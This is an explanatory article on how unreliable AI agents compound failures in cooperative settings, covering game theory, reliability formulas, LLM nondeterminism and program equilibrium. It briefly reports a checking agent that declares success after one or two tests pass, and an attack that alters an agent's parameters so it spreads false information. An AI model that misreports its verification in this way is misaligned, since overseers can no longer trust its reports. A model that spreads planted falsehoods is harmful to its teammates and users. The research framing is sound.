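# How individual unreliability compounds when many AI agents must cooperate

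## What unreliable agents and joint cooperation are

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, the philosopher David Hume argued that two neighbours who own a meadow in common can agree to drain it. Each can easily learn what the other intends, and each sees that the whole project will be abandoned if he fails to do his part. Hume thought a thousand owners could hardly agree at all. They would struggle to settle on so complicated a plan and struggle more to carry it out, and each would look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the others.

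*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) quotes this passage and then points out that large groups often do cooperate. One example is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-approved cartel of more than 7,000 producers that accounts for over 90% of Canadian output. The federation monitors its members' sales, and a producer who breaks the rules risks fines, legal action and ultimately the loss of the farm. Economists call this a targeted sanction because it falls on the offender alone. Hume's neighbours rely instead on a collective punishment, since if one of them fails, both go without a drained meadow.

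An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a company or a computer program, and an unreliable agent is one that sometimes fails. A failure rate that hardly matters in one agent can ruin a joint project that needs a thousand of them. Whether it does depends on how the project combines the agents' contributions and how the other agents respond to a failure. Economists and computer engineers have studied for decades how such failures affect joint projects as the number of agents grows. The problem now also concerns AI developers, who build software out of many cooperating AI agents.

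### The basic games

Game theory describes such situations as games, each with a set of players, the actions open to them and the payoff each player gets from every combination of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the usual story of two arrested robbers in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one player.

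| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **You defect** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

Any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce the same dilemma. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome where no player could gain by changing just its own action.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to larger groups. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's version, every player receives a payoff equal to the fraction of the group that cooperates, and each player who cooperates loses a fixed amount. Suppose that amount is 0.4 and the group has ten members. A player who cooperates gains 0.1 from doing so but loses 0.4, so each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do. Yet if all ten defect they get nothing, whereas if all ten cooperate they get 0.6 each. With only two players and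 the same loss of 0.4, a player who cooperates gains 0.5 from doing so, which makes cooperating worthwhile even for a selfish player. This effect of group size is part of Hume's contrast between the two neighbours and the thousand.

Some joint projects fail even though nobody gains from letting the others down. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) analyses a game in which each player picks an effort level from 1 to 7 and earns $0.60, plus $0.20 times the group's lowest effort, minus $0.10 times their own. Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1, but a player who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 earns only $0.10. Every outcome in which all players choose the same level is a Nash equilibrium, including the worst one, so the difficulty is knowing what the others will do. Crawford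 traces the game back to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters catch the stag only if all of them keep at it, but any of them could leave to hunt rabbits alone.

Most cooperation takes place between parties who expect to meet again. In a repeated game, the same players play round after round and can reward or punish each other for earlier moves. How much this matters depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. The mathematician John Nash noted in the early 1950s that one can also read δ as the probability that the game continues. Experimenters use this second reading, ending the game after each round with a probability that the players know (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*).

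If both players in the prisoner's dilemma above follow a strategy called grim trigger, they cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. A player who defects first gains 2 once (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Discounted by a factor of δ per round, the later losses add up to 2δ/(1 − δ), which is at least as large as the gain when δ is 0.5 or more. Patient players can therefore keep cooperating, even though they would defect in a single-round game. The calculation assumes that nobody defects by accident.

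### Language-model agents and teams of them

A large language model is a program that takes a text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model writes a request to search the web or run a program, other software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

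A team of agents is several copies of one model, or several different models, that each work from their own text and exchange messages. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* focuses on a common arrangement in which a lead agent divides a task, gives the pieces to subagents and combines their results. It also warns developers that every additional agent is another potential point of failure.

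The output of such an agent varies between runs of the same request. Much of this variation is deliberate, because developers usually have the model pick each token at random according to its probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes this randomness from randomness that the computing system introduces, which persists even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025), Horace He and colleagues sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

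The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order changes with the number of other requests the server is handling. When He and colleagues rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test, however, the fixed order took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

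Rounding affects some token probabilities more than others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured token probabilities over repeated runs of four models and found significant variation where a token's probability lay between 0.1 and 0.9, but much less where it was close to 0 or 1. An agent is therefore most likely to behave differently on a second run where two continuations are both plausible. A small early difference can also grow, because everything the model writes later builds on it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in models that reason at length before answering, rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of reasoning and change the accuracy of the answers.

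A model whose answers vary is not necessarily unreliable, since the answers can all be correct, as both of the birthplaces given for Feynman are. Conversely, a perfectly repeatable model can make the same mistake every time, and identical copies of it given identical prompts would then all make that mistake together.

### Five kinds of unreliability

A *tremble* is a slip in which an agent does something other than what it intended. The noise rate, ε, is the probability that a single agent trembles on a single occasion. In a typical case from Anthropic's guide, an agent with more than 40 tools across several business platforms often confuses similar operations and selects the wrong one, though it may well select the right one on the next attempt.

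In a *misperception*, an agent's action goes as intended, but another agent misreads it. Teams of language models are prone to this because their members mostly learn about each other's work through summaries. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether the model could still answer factual questions about the original. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is very weak by current standards, so we can infer little about today's models from these figures, but any chain of agents that pass on summaries also rewrites information repeatedly.

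An agent may also *drop out*, meaning that it stops before it has done its part. The obvious case is a crash. A less visible case is an agent that is supposed to check other agents' work but declares success after one or two tests pass, so the work looks checked to the rest of the team. Anthropic calls this the most significant failure of checking agents.

A *bad apple* always takes the uncooperative action, whatever the other agents do and whatever rewards or threats it faces. Economists call such a player a commitment type. It need not be malicious. Hammond and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers altered an agent's internal parameters so that it treated false information as knowledge. Such an agent would keep giving its teammates the false information without intending to deceive them.

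A *shared fault* affects many agents at once because they have the same model, prompt or information. Hammond and colleagues expect shared faults to be common, since only a few companies can afford to build the most capable models and many agents run on them. In 2025 Anthropic published a postmortem on three bugs that had intermittently degraded Claude's responses. A team made up only of Claude agents was exposed to all three, and any Claude agents added to check its work would have been exposed too.

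The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Retrying helps with a tremble but not with a bad apple, which the group has to exclude or outvote. Outvoting works only while faulty agents are a minority, and a shared fault can make them the majority.

### Inability and unwillingness

Any of these failures may look like a choice from outside, because an agent that tried and failed can leave the same gap in the work as one that never tried. It helps the group to know whether the agent was unwilling or unable, because incentives can persuade an unwilling agent to do the work but can't make an incapable one able to do it.

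A group often cannot tell whether an agent failed through carelessness or bad luck, because monitoring, the information agents receive about one another's actions, tends to reveal results but not intentions. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, an agent's effort sets only the probability that its task succeeds, and the other players receive signals that depend only on successes and failures. Suppose a diligent agent succeeds 90% of the time and a careless one 80%. An observer who thought an agent equally likely to be either, and then saw it fail once, should put the odds at two to one that it was careless. If the group punishes on that evidence, a third of its punishments will fall on diligent agents.

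More observations would improve the odds, but an unwilling agent has reason to pass off its defection as an accident, as Hume's owners do with their pretexts. It has more reason to do so if the group excuses every accident.

Hammond and colleagues draw a related distinction between two kinds of group failure. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents fail to cooperate despite having the same goal. *Conflict* occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when users of a common resource exhaust it. The term covers any outcome in such a setting that could have been better for some party without being worse for another. To demonstrate miscoordination, they trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions that they took to require pulling over to the left. Each model followed its own rule,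 but because the rules were incompatible, the two together failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

They expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other. Conflict may not decline, because more capable agents can also be better at pursuing their separate interests. In this scheme, the lowest-effort game is close to miscoordination, and the prisoner's dilemma is a case of conflict. Unreliable members can do damage in both.

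### How unreliability spreads through a group

One way an agent's failure can harm a joint project is directly, when a missing or faulty part spoils the result. Crawford observes that in the lowest-effort game, the smallest contribution limits the result, so any effort the others make beyond that level is wasted. This loss occurs even if nobody notices or reacts to the failure. Its size depends on how the project combines contributions. Under a unanimity rule, the project succeeds only if every agent does its part, so a single failure makes the whole project fail. Under a threshold rule, it succeeds if at least *k* of *n* agents do their parts, so it can tolerate up to *n* − *k* failures.

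The other way unreliability compounds is through incentives. Agents withdraw their own cooperation when they see a failure or expect one. Suppose a player in the lowest-effort game is choosing between effort 7 and effort 1 and believes that everyone else will pick one of those two. Effort 1 earns a certain $0.70. Effort 7 earns $1.30 if all the others also choose 7 and $0.10 otherwise, so it has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that they all choose 7 is more than one half. With one partner, the player needs more than 50% confidence in that partner. In a group of sixteen whose members choose independently, the player needs more than 95% confidence in each of the other fifteen. A small doubt about each of them is then reason enough to choose 1, so cooperation can collapse before anyone has failed. Crawford notes that such beliefs are self-confirming, because players who expect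 low effort choose it themselves.

The two routes also interact. Hume's neighbours do their part because each is *pivotal*, meaning that his own action changes the joint outcome. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider a group whose members learn after each round only whether everyone cooperated. If nobody ever slips, each member is pivotal however large the group is, and the threat of abandoning the project can keep everyone cooperating. But if each member occasionally slips, a large group will see a failure in almost every round whatever any one member does, so the threat gives that member very little reason to cooperate.

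## How separate failures add up

Multiplying probabilities gives a first estimate of how often a large group sees a failure. The estimate assumes that each agent fails independently with probability ε, and that nobody reacts to a failure or repairs it. These assumptions leave out incentives, so the results cover only the direct damage that failures do to the joint result.

### When every agent must succeed

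One agent does its part with probability 1 − ε. Two independent agents both do theirs with probability (1 − ε) × (1 − ε), and each further agent multiplies the result by 1 − ε again. Under a unanimity rule, a group of *n* agents therefore succeeds with probability

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 1%, joint success is 90% for 10 agents, 37% for 100 and about 0.004% for 1,000. It drops below 50% at 69 agents.

Solving the formula for ε gives the noise rate a group can tolerate. For a 90% chance of success, that rate is about 1% for a group of 10 agents, 0.1% for 100 and 0.01% for 1,000. It shrinks roughly as 1/*n* because (1 − ε)^n is close to e^(−εn) when ε is small. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes a short proof that the exact value never exceeds this approximation. The chance of success therefore depends almost entirely on εn, the expected number of failures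 on one occasion. For a 90% chance, εn must be no more than about 0.1, whatever the group's size.

If the agents differ in reliability, the formula multiplies their individual success probabilities. An agent that always fails has a success probability of zero, so one such agent makes failure certain in a group of any size.

### When enough agents must succeed

For a threshold rule, start with the probability that one particular set of *i* agents succeeds while all the rest fail, which is (1 − ε)^i × ε^(n − i). There are C(n, i) ways to choose such a set, where C(n, i) is the binomial coefficient n!/(i!(n − i)!). Adding up the acceptable cases gives

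P(success) = Σ C(n, i) (1 − ε)^i ε^(n − i), summed from i = k to i = n

Reliability engineers call this the k-out-of-n formula, and Adams's *Binomial Distribution And The “k-out-of-n” Case* sets it out for use at NASA. *Reliability of Series and Parallel Systems with Correlated Nodes* (2016) explains its two extremes. A series system needs all *n* components, which is the unanimity rule, and a parallel system needs only one.

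Even a little tolerance helps a lot. With 100 agents and ε at 1%, allowing one failure raises the chance of success from 37% to 74%, and allowing two raises it to 92%. If 90 of 100 agents are enough, the group succeeds about 99% of the time even with ε at 5%, where a unanimity rule would give it 0.6%. (A threshold also weakens each member's incentive to contribute, since the others can often manage without it.)

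Under a threshold rule, whether a larger group does better depends on how ε compares with the share of failures the rule tolerates. That share is 10% in every row of the table except the first.

| Noise rate and rule | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 5%, all needed | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| ε = 5%, 90% needed | 91% | 99% | over 99.99% |
| ε = 15%, 90% needed | 54% | 10% | 0.0002% |

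The law of large numbers explains the pattern. The share of agents that fail averages ε, with a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε)/n), so it varies less as the group grows. When ε is 15%, the standard deviation is 11 percentage points for 10 agents, 3.6 for 100 and 1.1 for 1,000. A group of ten will therefore often keep its failures to 10%, but a group of a thousand would have to fall more than four standard deviations below its average to do so. When ε is 5%, the smaller variation helps larger groups because it makes unusually high failure rates less likely.

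Agents that always fail permanently use up part of the group's tolerance for failure. Suppose that five of the 100 agents always fail and the other 95 each fail 5% of the time. The group can then tolerate only five more failures, but the 95 agents produce nearly five on average, so its chance of success falls from 99% to 66%. If ten agents always fail, the remaining 90 must all succeed, which happens only 1% of the time.

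The formula also assumes that the step combining the agents' work never fails. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *More Agents, More Reliable?*. If the combining step fails with probability *v*, and the probability that too many agents fail is *F*, the system fails with probability v + (1 − v)F. Adding agents cannot bring this below *v*. They had three models read the official hazard statements for nine chemical substances and took a majority vote. On the substances with several statements, the best model made no errors in 70 runs, the middle one failed in 7 of 69 and the weakest in 30 of 70. The vote failed once, when a server error removed one model's answer and one of the remaining two had left out a statement. Voting was much more reliable than using either of the weaker models, but not clearly better than using the best one alone. Nine substances are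 too few to say much about these particular models.

### Faults that all agents share

Now suppose that with probability *c* a shared fault disables every agent at once, for example because the company that runs their model has an outage. Otherwise each agent fails independently with probability *e*. An agent's total failure rate is then ε = c + (1 − c)e. Safety engineers call this the beta-factor model, and Tunctürk and colleagues use a version of it. We can isolate the effect of sharing by holding ε fixed and varying how much of it comes from the shared fault.

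Under a unanimity rule, the group succeeds if the shared fault does not occur and no agent fails separately, which has probability (1 − c)(1 − e)^n. Substituting for *e* gives (1 − ε)^n / (1 − c)^(n − 1). The denominator is less than 1, so the probability of success is higher than with independent failures. Under a threshold rule, the probability of success is (1 − c) times the binomial sum, with *e* in place of ε. The next table shows both cases for 100 agents with ε at 5%.

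| Part of ε that comes from the shared fault | All 100 needed | 90 of 100 needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 98.9% |
| Half | 7.3% | 97.5% |
| All | 95% | 95% |

Under unanimity, shared faults raise the group's success rate because they concentrate failures in fewer attempts. Ten failures that occur in the same attempt spoil one attempt instead of ten. A group that can tolerate some failures does better when they are spread out, because it can still succeed when a few agents fail but not when a hundred fail at once. If all failures are shared, the agents always succeed or fail together, so the group is exactly as reliable as a single agent under either rule.

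Under a threshold, the damage from shared failures is small in the table but matters more in larger groups. A thousand agents with independent failures and a 90% threshold would fail less than once in a billion attempts. If half of the 5% failure rate comes from shared failures, the group fails once in 40 attempts, and adding more agents does not lower that rate.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a slightly different model, in which all agents share a single outcome, good or bad, with probability ρ and otherwise act independently. Joint success is then a weighted average, ρ(1 − ε) + (1 − ρ)*I*, where *I* is the probability of success with independent failures. Shared outcomes therefore help a group if *I* is below 1 − ε, the success rate of one agent, and hurt it if *I* is above. They help under any unanimity rule with two or more agents, and under a threshold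 that is too strict for how reliable the agents are. If ε is 15% and 90 of 100 agents must succeed, fully shared faults would raise the group's success rate from 10% to 85%.

If *n* agents each fail with probability ε, the probability that they all succeed can lie anywhere between 1 − nε (or zero, if that is negative) and 1 − ε, depending on how their failures are related. With ε at 1%, the range for ten agents is 90% to 99%. For a hundred, it is 0% to 99%, which is too wide to be useful. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) narrows such ranges by measuring how often agents fail together, and reports that two copies of one model both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either did. If each copy failed 10% of the time with that much overlap, a task that needed only one of them to succeed would still fail 9.5% of the time, compared with 1% if their failures were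 independent.

### Chains of dependent steps

In a chain, each step uses the result of the step before. If any error spoils the final result, the chance of success is again (1 − ε)^n, but *n* is now the total number of steps across all agents. With ε at 1%, one agent that does 100 steps has a 37% chance of finishing correctly, and so do ten agents that do ten steps each. Dividing up the work doesn't in itself make failure more likely, but it usually adds steps, because the agents have to hand over their results and somebody has to combine them. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies this formula to language models and calls the result the compound error problem.

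The same arithmetic also makes small gains in accuracy valuable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the longest task that an agent with error rate ε per step can finish with probability *s*, which is ln(s)/ln(1 − ε) steps. An agent with a 1% error rate has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and one with a 0.1% error rate has the same chance of finishing 693. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

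### Detecting errors and trying again

Suppose that a check catches each error with probability *d* and never rejects correct work, and that the agent redoes the step whenever the check catches something. Let *r* be the probability that the step ends up correct. Either the agent gets it right at once, or it makes an error that the check catches and is back where it started, so r = (1 − ε) + εd × r. Solving for *r* gives

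r = (1 − ε)/(1 − εd)

When ε is small, this has nearly the same effect as lowering the noise rate from ε to ε(1 − d), because only the uncaught errors remain. With ε at 1% and a check that catches 90% of errors, a 100-step chain succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%. Allowing only one retry per step gives almost the same figure, so improving the check helps more than adding retries. Retries make long chains more feasible, but success still falls with length, and a 1,000-step chain succeeds only 36% of the time.

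Retrying fixes only errors that a fresh attempt might avoid. If half of the 1% error rate per step comes from steps that the agent would get wrong every time, a 100-step chain has a 61% chance of success even with a perfect check and unlimited retries.

Where no check is available, agents can repeat a step and compare the answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes sampling answers to each step until one is ahead of every other by *k* votes. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, this picks the right one with probability 1/(1 + (ε/(1 − ε))^k), where ε is the error rate per answer. The method was tested on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. At an error rate of 1%, a lead of three votes would give a 34% chance of finishing without a mistake,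 and a lead of four would give 99%. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

Meyerson and colleagues' actual run used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model with an error rate below 1%, and completed the whole puzzle without an error using a lead of three votes. The task suited the method because the prompt stated the correct strategy and each agent had to make only one move. Even so, a few steps were much harder than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of voting. They also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, which reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

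Retrying a step that affects the outside world can also duplicate its effect. An agent that gets no reply after sending a payment can't tell whether the payment failed or only the reply went missing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites one benchmark in which simply retrying after a lost reply duplicated the action in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, attaching a unique key to every request, so the receiving system could recognise repeats, cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

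Catching an error late can still help if it has not yet done irreversible harm. Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or lost. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost. With no recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about 60% survive. But recovery requires an agent to act on evidence of the error. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of real multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, information contradicting the error was present before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because the sample included only failed runs, these figures don't measure how often agents catch errors in general.

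### How real agents depart from the assumptions

The unanimity formula assumes that failures are independent, so it is too pessimistic when they cluster, and there is good evidence that they do. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 connected software tasks. Multiplying the success rates of the individual tasks predicted that 41% of the 20-task chains would succeed, but 74% did. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not check every intermediate result. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to correlated competence, meaning that a model that copes with the early tasks in a chain tends to cope with the later ones too. This effect can be large. If half of all runs have no errors and the other half have an error rate of 2% per step, the average rate is 1%, but 57% of 100-step runs succeed, compared with 37% if every run had the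 average rate.

Clustering makes the formulas overestimate the benefit of retries and other kinds of redundancy. Wan and colleagues also ran every task five times. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-mini, succeeded in 68.5% of its runs. If every run had independently had that chance of success, the model would have passed all five attempts on 15% of tasks and at least one on 99.7%. It actually passed all five on 42%, and no model in the study passed at least one on more than 92.3%. Each model passed some tasks every time and failed others every time.

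The assumption of a constant error rate is harder to assess. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent's chance of failing is the same for every minute a task would take a human. He withdrew the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton estimated that the failure rate fell during a task for every model. If so, a constant rate that fits medium-length tasks overstates the chance of failure on long tasks and understates it on short ones.

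Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this inference doesn't follow, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose that half of all tasks have an error rate of 1% per step and half have 10%. The average failure rate among tasks that are still running drops from 5.5% at the first step to 2.2% after 20 steps because most of the hard tasks have already failed, even though no task has become safer. Repeated runs of the same task can help to separate the two explanations. Zhao used them to reanalyse data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and found no evidence that failure rates fall within a task. For the five strongest models in an older data release, the results pointed to a rate that does not fall, under assumptions that the data cannot confirm. In a newer release, the results depended on how METR had obtained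 the times humans take to complete the tasks.

Sinha and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They gave models a simple job of looking up numbers and keeping a running total, then planted errors in the record of earlier turns. Models became more likely to err after seeing their own mistakes, though models that reason before answering did not. The effect of earlier mistakes makes no difference if a single error ruins the chain, but it matters a great deal if the agent might recover. Accuracy also declined somewhat in long runs even when the record contained no errors, so using a noise rate measured on short tasks in the formula can overestimate reliability on long ones.

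Leaving out repair generally makes the predictions too pessimistic, as the retry formula shows, but leaving out how agents react to each other can make them wrong in either direction. A group does better than predicted if its members cover for an agent that fails, and it can do far worse if they expect failure and reduce their own effort. Suppose that each player in the lowest-effort game intends high effort but slips to the lowest level 1% of the time. High effort is worthwhile only if the chance that all the other players make it is more than one half. With 70 players, that chance is just under one half, so a player who knows the odds does better to choose the lowest effort. Multiplying the individual success rates gives the group about a 49% chance of success, but if every player reasons this way, the chance is practically zero.

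## Conditional commitments among parties that may fail

A conditional commitment is a binding promise to cooperate if specified others cooperate or have promised to. Such commitments could reassure agents that doubt whether the others will do their part, as in the lowest-effort game. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also remove the temptation to defect, since a player who defects loses the other's cooperation. But if each party's promise depends on the others' promises, it is not obvious how any of them can take effect. Even when they do, a party may fail to do what it promised.

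### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which the players submit computer programs instead of choosing actions. Each program can read the text of the others before it picks an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no player could gain by submitting a different program.

For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz proposes a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most the payoff for mutual defection. Neither player therefore has a reason to switch, even though they play only once. This avoids the circularity of two promises that each depend on the other, because a program can compare two texts without working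 out what either would do.

Tennenholtz extends the idea to any number of players. Each program checks the others in turn, and if one differs, it joins the remaining players in holding the deviating player's payoff as low as possible. He proves that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every player at least as much as it could secure if all the others punished it. Results of this kind, which economists call folk theorems, allow unfair outcomes as well as fair ones. In an interview (Filan 2026, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time.

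Tennenholtz sets faulty programs aside by assuming that anyone who submits one receives a terrible payoff and everyone else an excellent one. But his equilibrium is very sensitive to differences that are not faults. Oesterheld points out that an extra space in one program is enough to break it. Writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of "if the programs are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect" would also break it. In either case, two players who both meant to cooperate would defect against each other.

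If programs in a group cooperate only when their texts are identical, every programmer must type exactly the same thing. If each of 100 programmers independently has a 1% chance of adding a stray character, all the texts match only 37% of the time. The programmers could avoid this by copying a single file, but then every program would share any mistake in that file.

A more tolerant program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written, and one way to do this is to search for a mathematical proof. In the simplest version that Oesterheld describes, a program cooperates if it can prove that "if this program cooperates, the other one does too". The proof is trivial against a copy of itself because both halves of the statement are equivalent, and extra spaces in the copy's code don't change that.

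In 2014, Barasz and colleagues proposed a version in which a program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Two such programs will cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Under the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P is provable, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes P true. This implication can be proved from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem P is provable, and both programs cooperate. Andrew Critch later showed that this still works if each program searches only proofs up to a large enough length limit, even if the two limits differ.

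Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell (2022) apply this line of thought to institutions, whose laws and constitutions make some of their decisions predictable to outsiders. For AI agents, the main obstacle is practical. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

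### Simulating the other player

A program can also predict its opponent's action by simulating the opponent. If both players submit a program that simulates the other and copies its action, each simulation starts another and they never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action. The programmer chooses ε, whereas the noise rate measures accidents.

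Suppose both players submit this program with ε at 5%. The first program will probably simulate the second, which will probably simulate the first, and so on, through 19 simulations on average, until one of the simulated programs reaches its random exit and cooperates. Each program before it in the chain copies the action of the program it simulated, so both players cooperate with certainty.

A player has little to gain from submitting a different program. In the prisoner's dilemma introduced earlier, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Against Oesterheld's program, a program that always defects averages 1.2, because it gets 5 in the 5% of cases where the random exit applies and 1 otherwise. A program that defects 10% of the time averages about 2.9, which is still less than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. With these payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium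 if ε, the probability of the random exit, is at most one third.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. He proves that other strategies for repeated two-player games can be turned into programs in the same way and keep their properties. His program also achieves mutual cooperation with proof-based programs. It either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, so a proof-based opponent can easily prove that its own cooperation will be returned.

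This design responds to failures in proportion. If an opponent defects by accident 1% of the time, Oesterheld's program still cooperates with it about 99% of the time, while the copy-matching program would defect if the opponent's code differed by a single space. The advantage shrinks if both programs and their simulations are error-prone. Suppose that every run, real or simulated, has a 1% chance of turning an intended cooperation into a defection. Each level copies the one below it, so an error at any level passes all the way up, as in a chain of dependent steps. With ε at 5%, each player cooperates only 83% of the time. With ε at 1%, which means 99 simulations on average, each cooperates only 50% of the time. A smaller ε makes the program harder to exploit but adds simulations, and with them more chances for error.

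### Three or more players

The natural extension to *n* players is to simulate all *n* − 1 others unless the random exit applies. Each run then starts (n − 1)(1 − ε) new simulations on average. With two players that number is below 1, so the process dies out. With three players and ε at 5% it is 1.9, so there are on average 3.6 simulations at the second level and about 613 at the tenth. The process would ever finish only about 5% of the time, which we calculated from a formula that Cooper and colleagues derive. The average falls below 1 only if ε exceeds 50% for three players and about 95% for twenty. A program that cooperates blindly 95% of the time offers hardly any protection against defectors.

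Sometimes a program needs to run only one simulation. Cooper and colleagues consider a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff and each defector keeps 2 for itself. In this game, a program can simulate one of the other two at random and copy its action, and cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is at most one third. Programs punish defection by defecting, which hurts every player, so they don't need to identify who defected first.

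That knowledge is essential when punishment targets a single player. In another of their games, players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 or take 8 for themselves, and player 1 can punish one of them only by transferring 3 from that player to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may have been reacting to a defection by player 3. Player 1 then can't tell which of them to punish, and Cooper and colleagues show that random single simulations cannot sustain cooperation.

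Their solution is to give all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts without simulating any program. If the count is three, it simulates every program, itself included, as though the count were zero, one and two. It does this by deleting numbers from the front of the list. Simulated programs always have a lower count than the program that runs them, so the process must end. This resembles a repeated game, because each program sees a history of what everyone did in earlier rounds and can identify the first defector.

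The number of simulations would still grow very rapidly if the programs ran every one from scratch. But most are duplicates, because there are only *n* different simulations for each count, so a program can store the results and reuse them. Twenty players with a count of 100 would need 2,000 stored results.

Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any number of players with access to shared randomness. If ε is small enough, their programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player strictly more than the others could hold that player down to. They also prove that the programs finish when one player submits a different program, provided that program meets certain conditions, such as running only finitely many simulations. The theory assigns no payoffs if the programs do not finish, so it does not cover an agent that drops out by running forever.

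Without shared randomness, each program draws its own random numbers, so the others may not detect a defection at the same time. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who get 10 gold pieces each if all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, but if any two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. Suppose one pirate's program defects three quarters of the time, in a pattern that each of the others' simulations detects at most three quarters of the time. Because the other two detect it independently, they both hire a lawyer in at most 9 of 16 cases. Even against the best available punishment, the defector averages more than 10, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues prove that no other simulation-based programs can sustain full cooperation, except programs that may or may not finish running depending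 on what the others do.

They recover a folk theorem without shared randomness for games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to every player's payoff, whatever the others do. This includes the basic public goods game but not a project with a unanimity or threshold rule, where the value of one agent's work depends on how many others do theirs.

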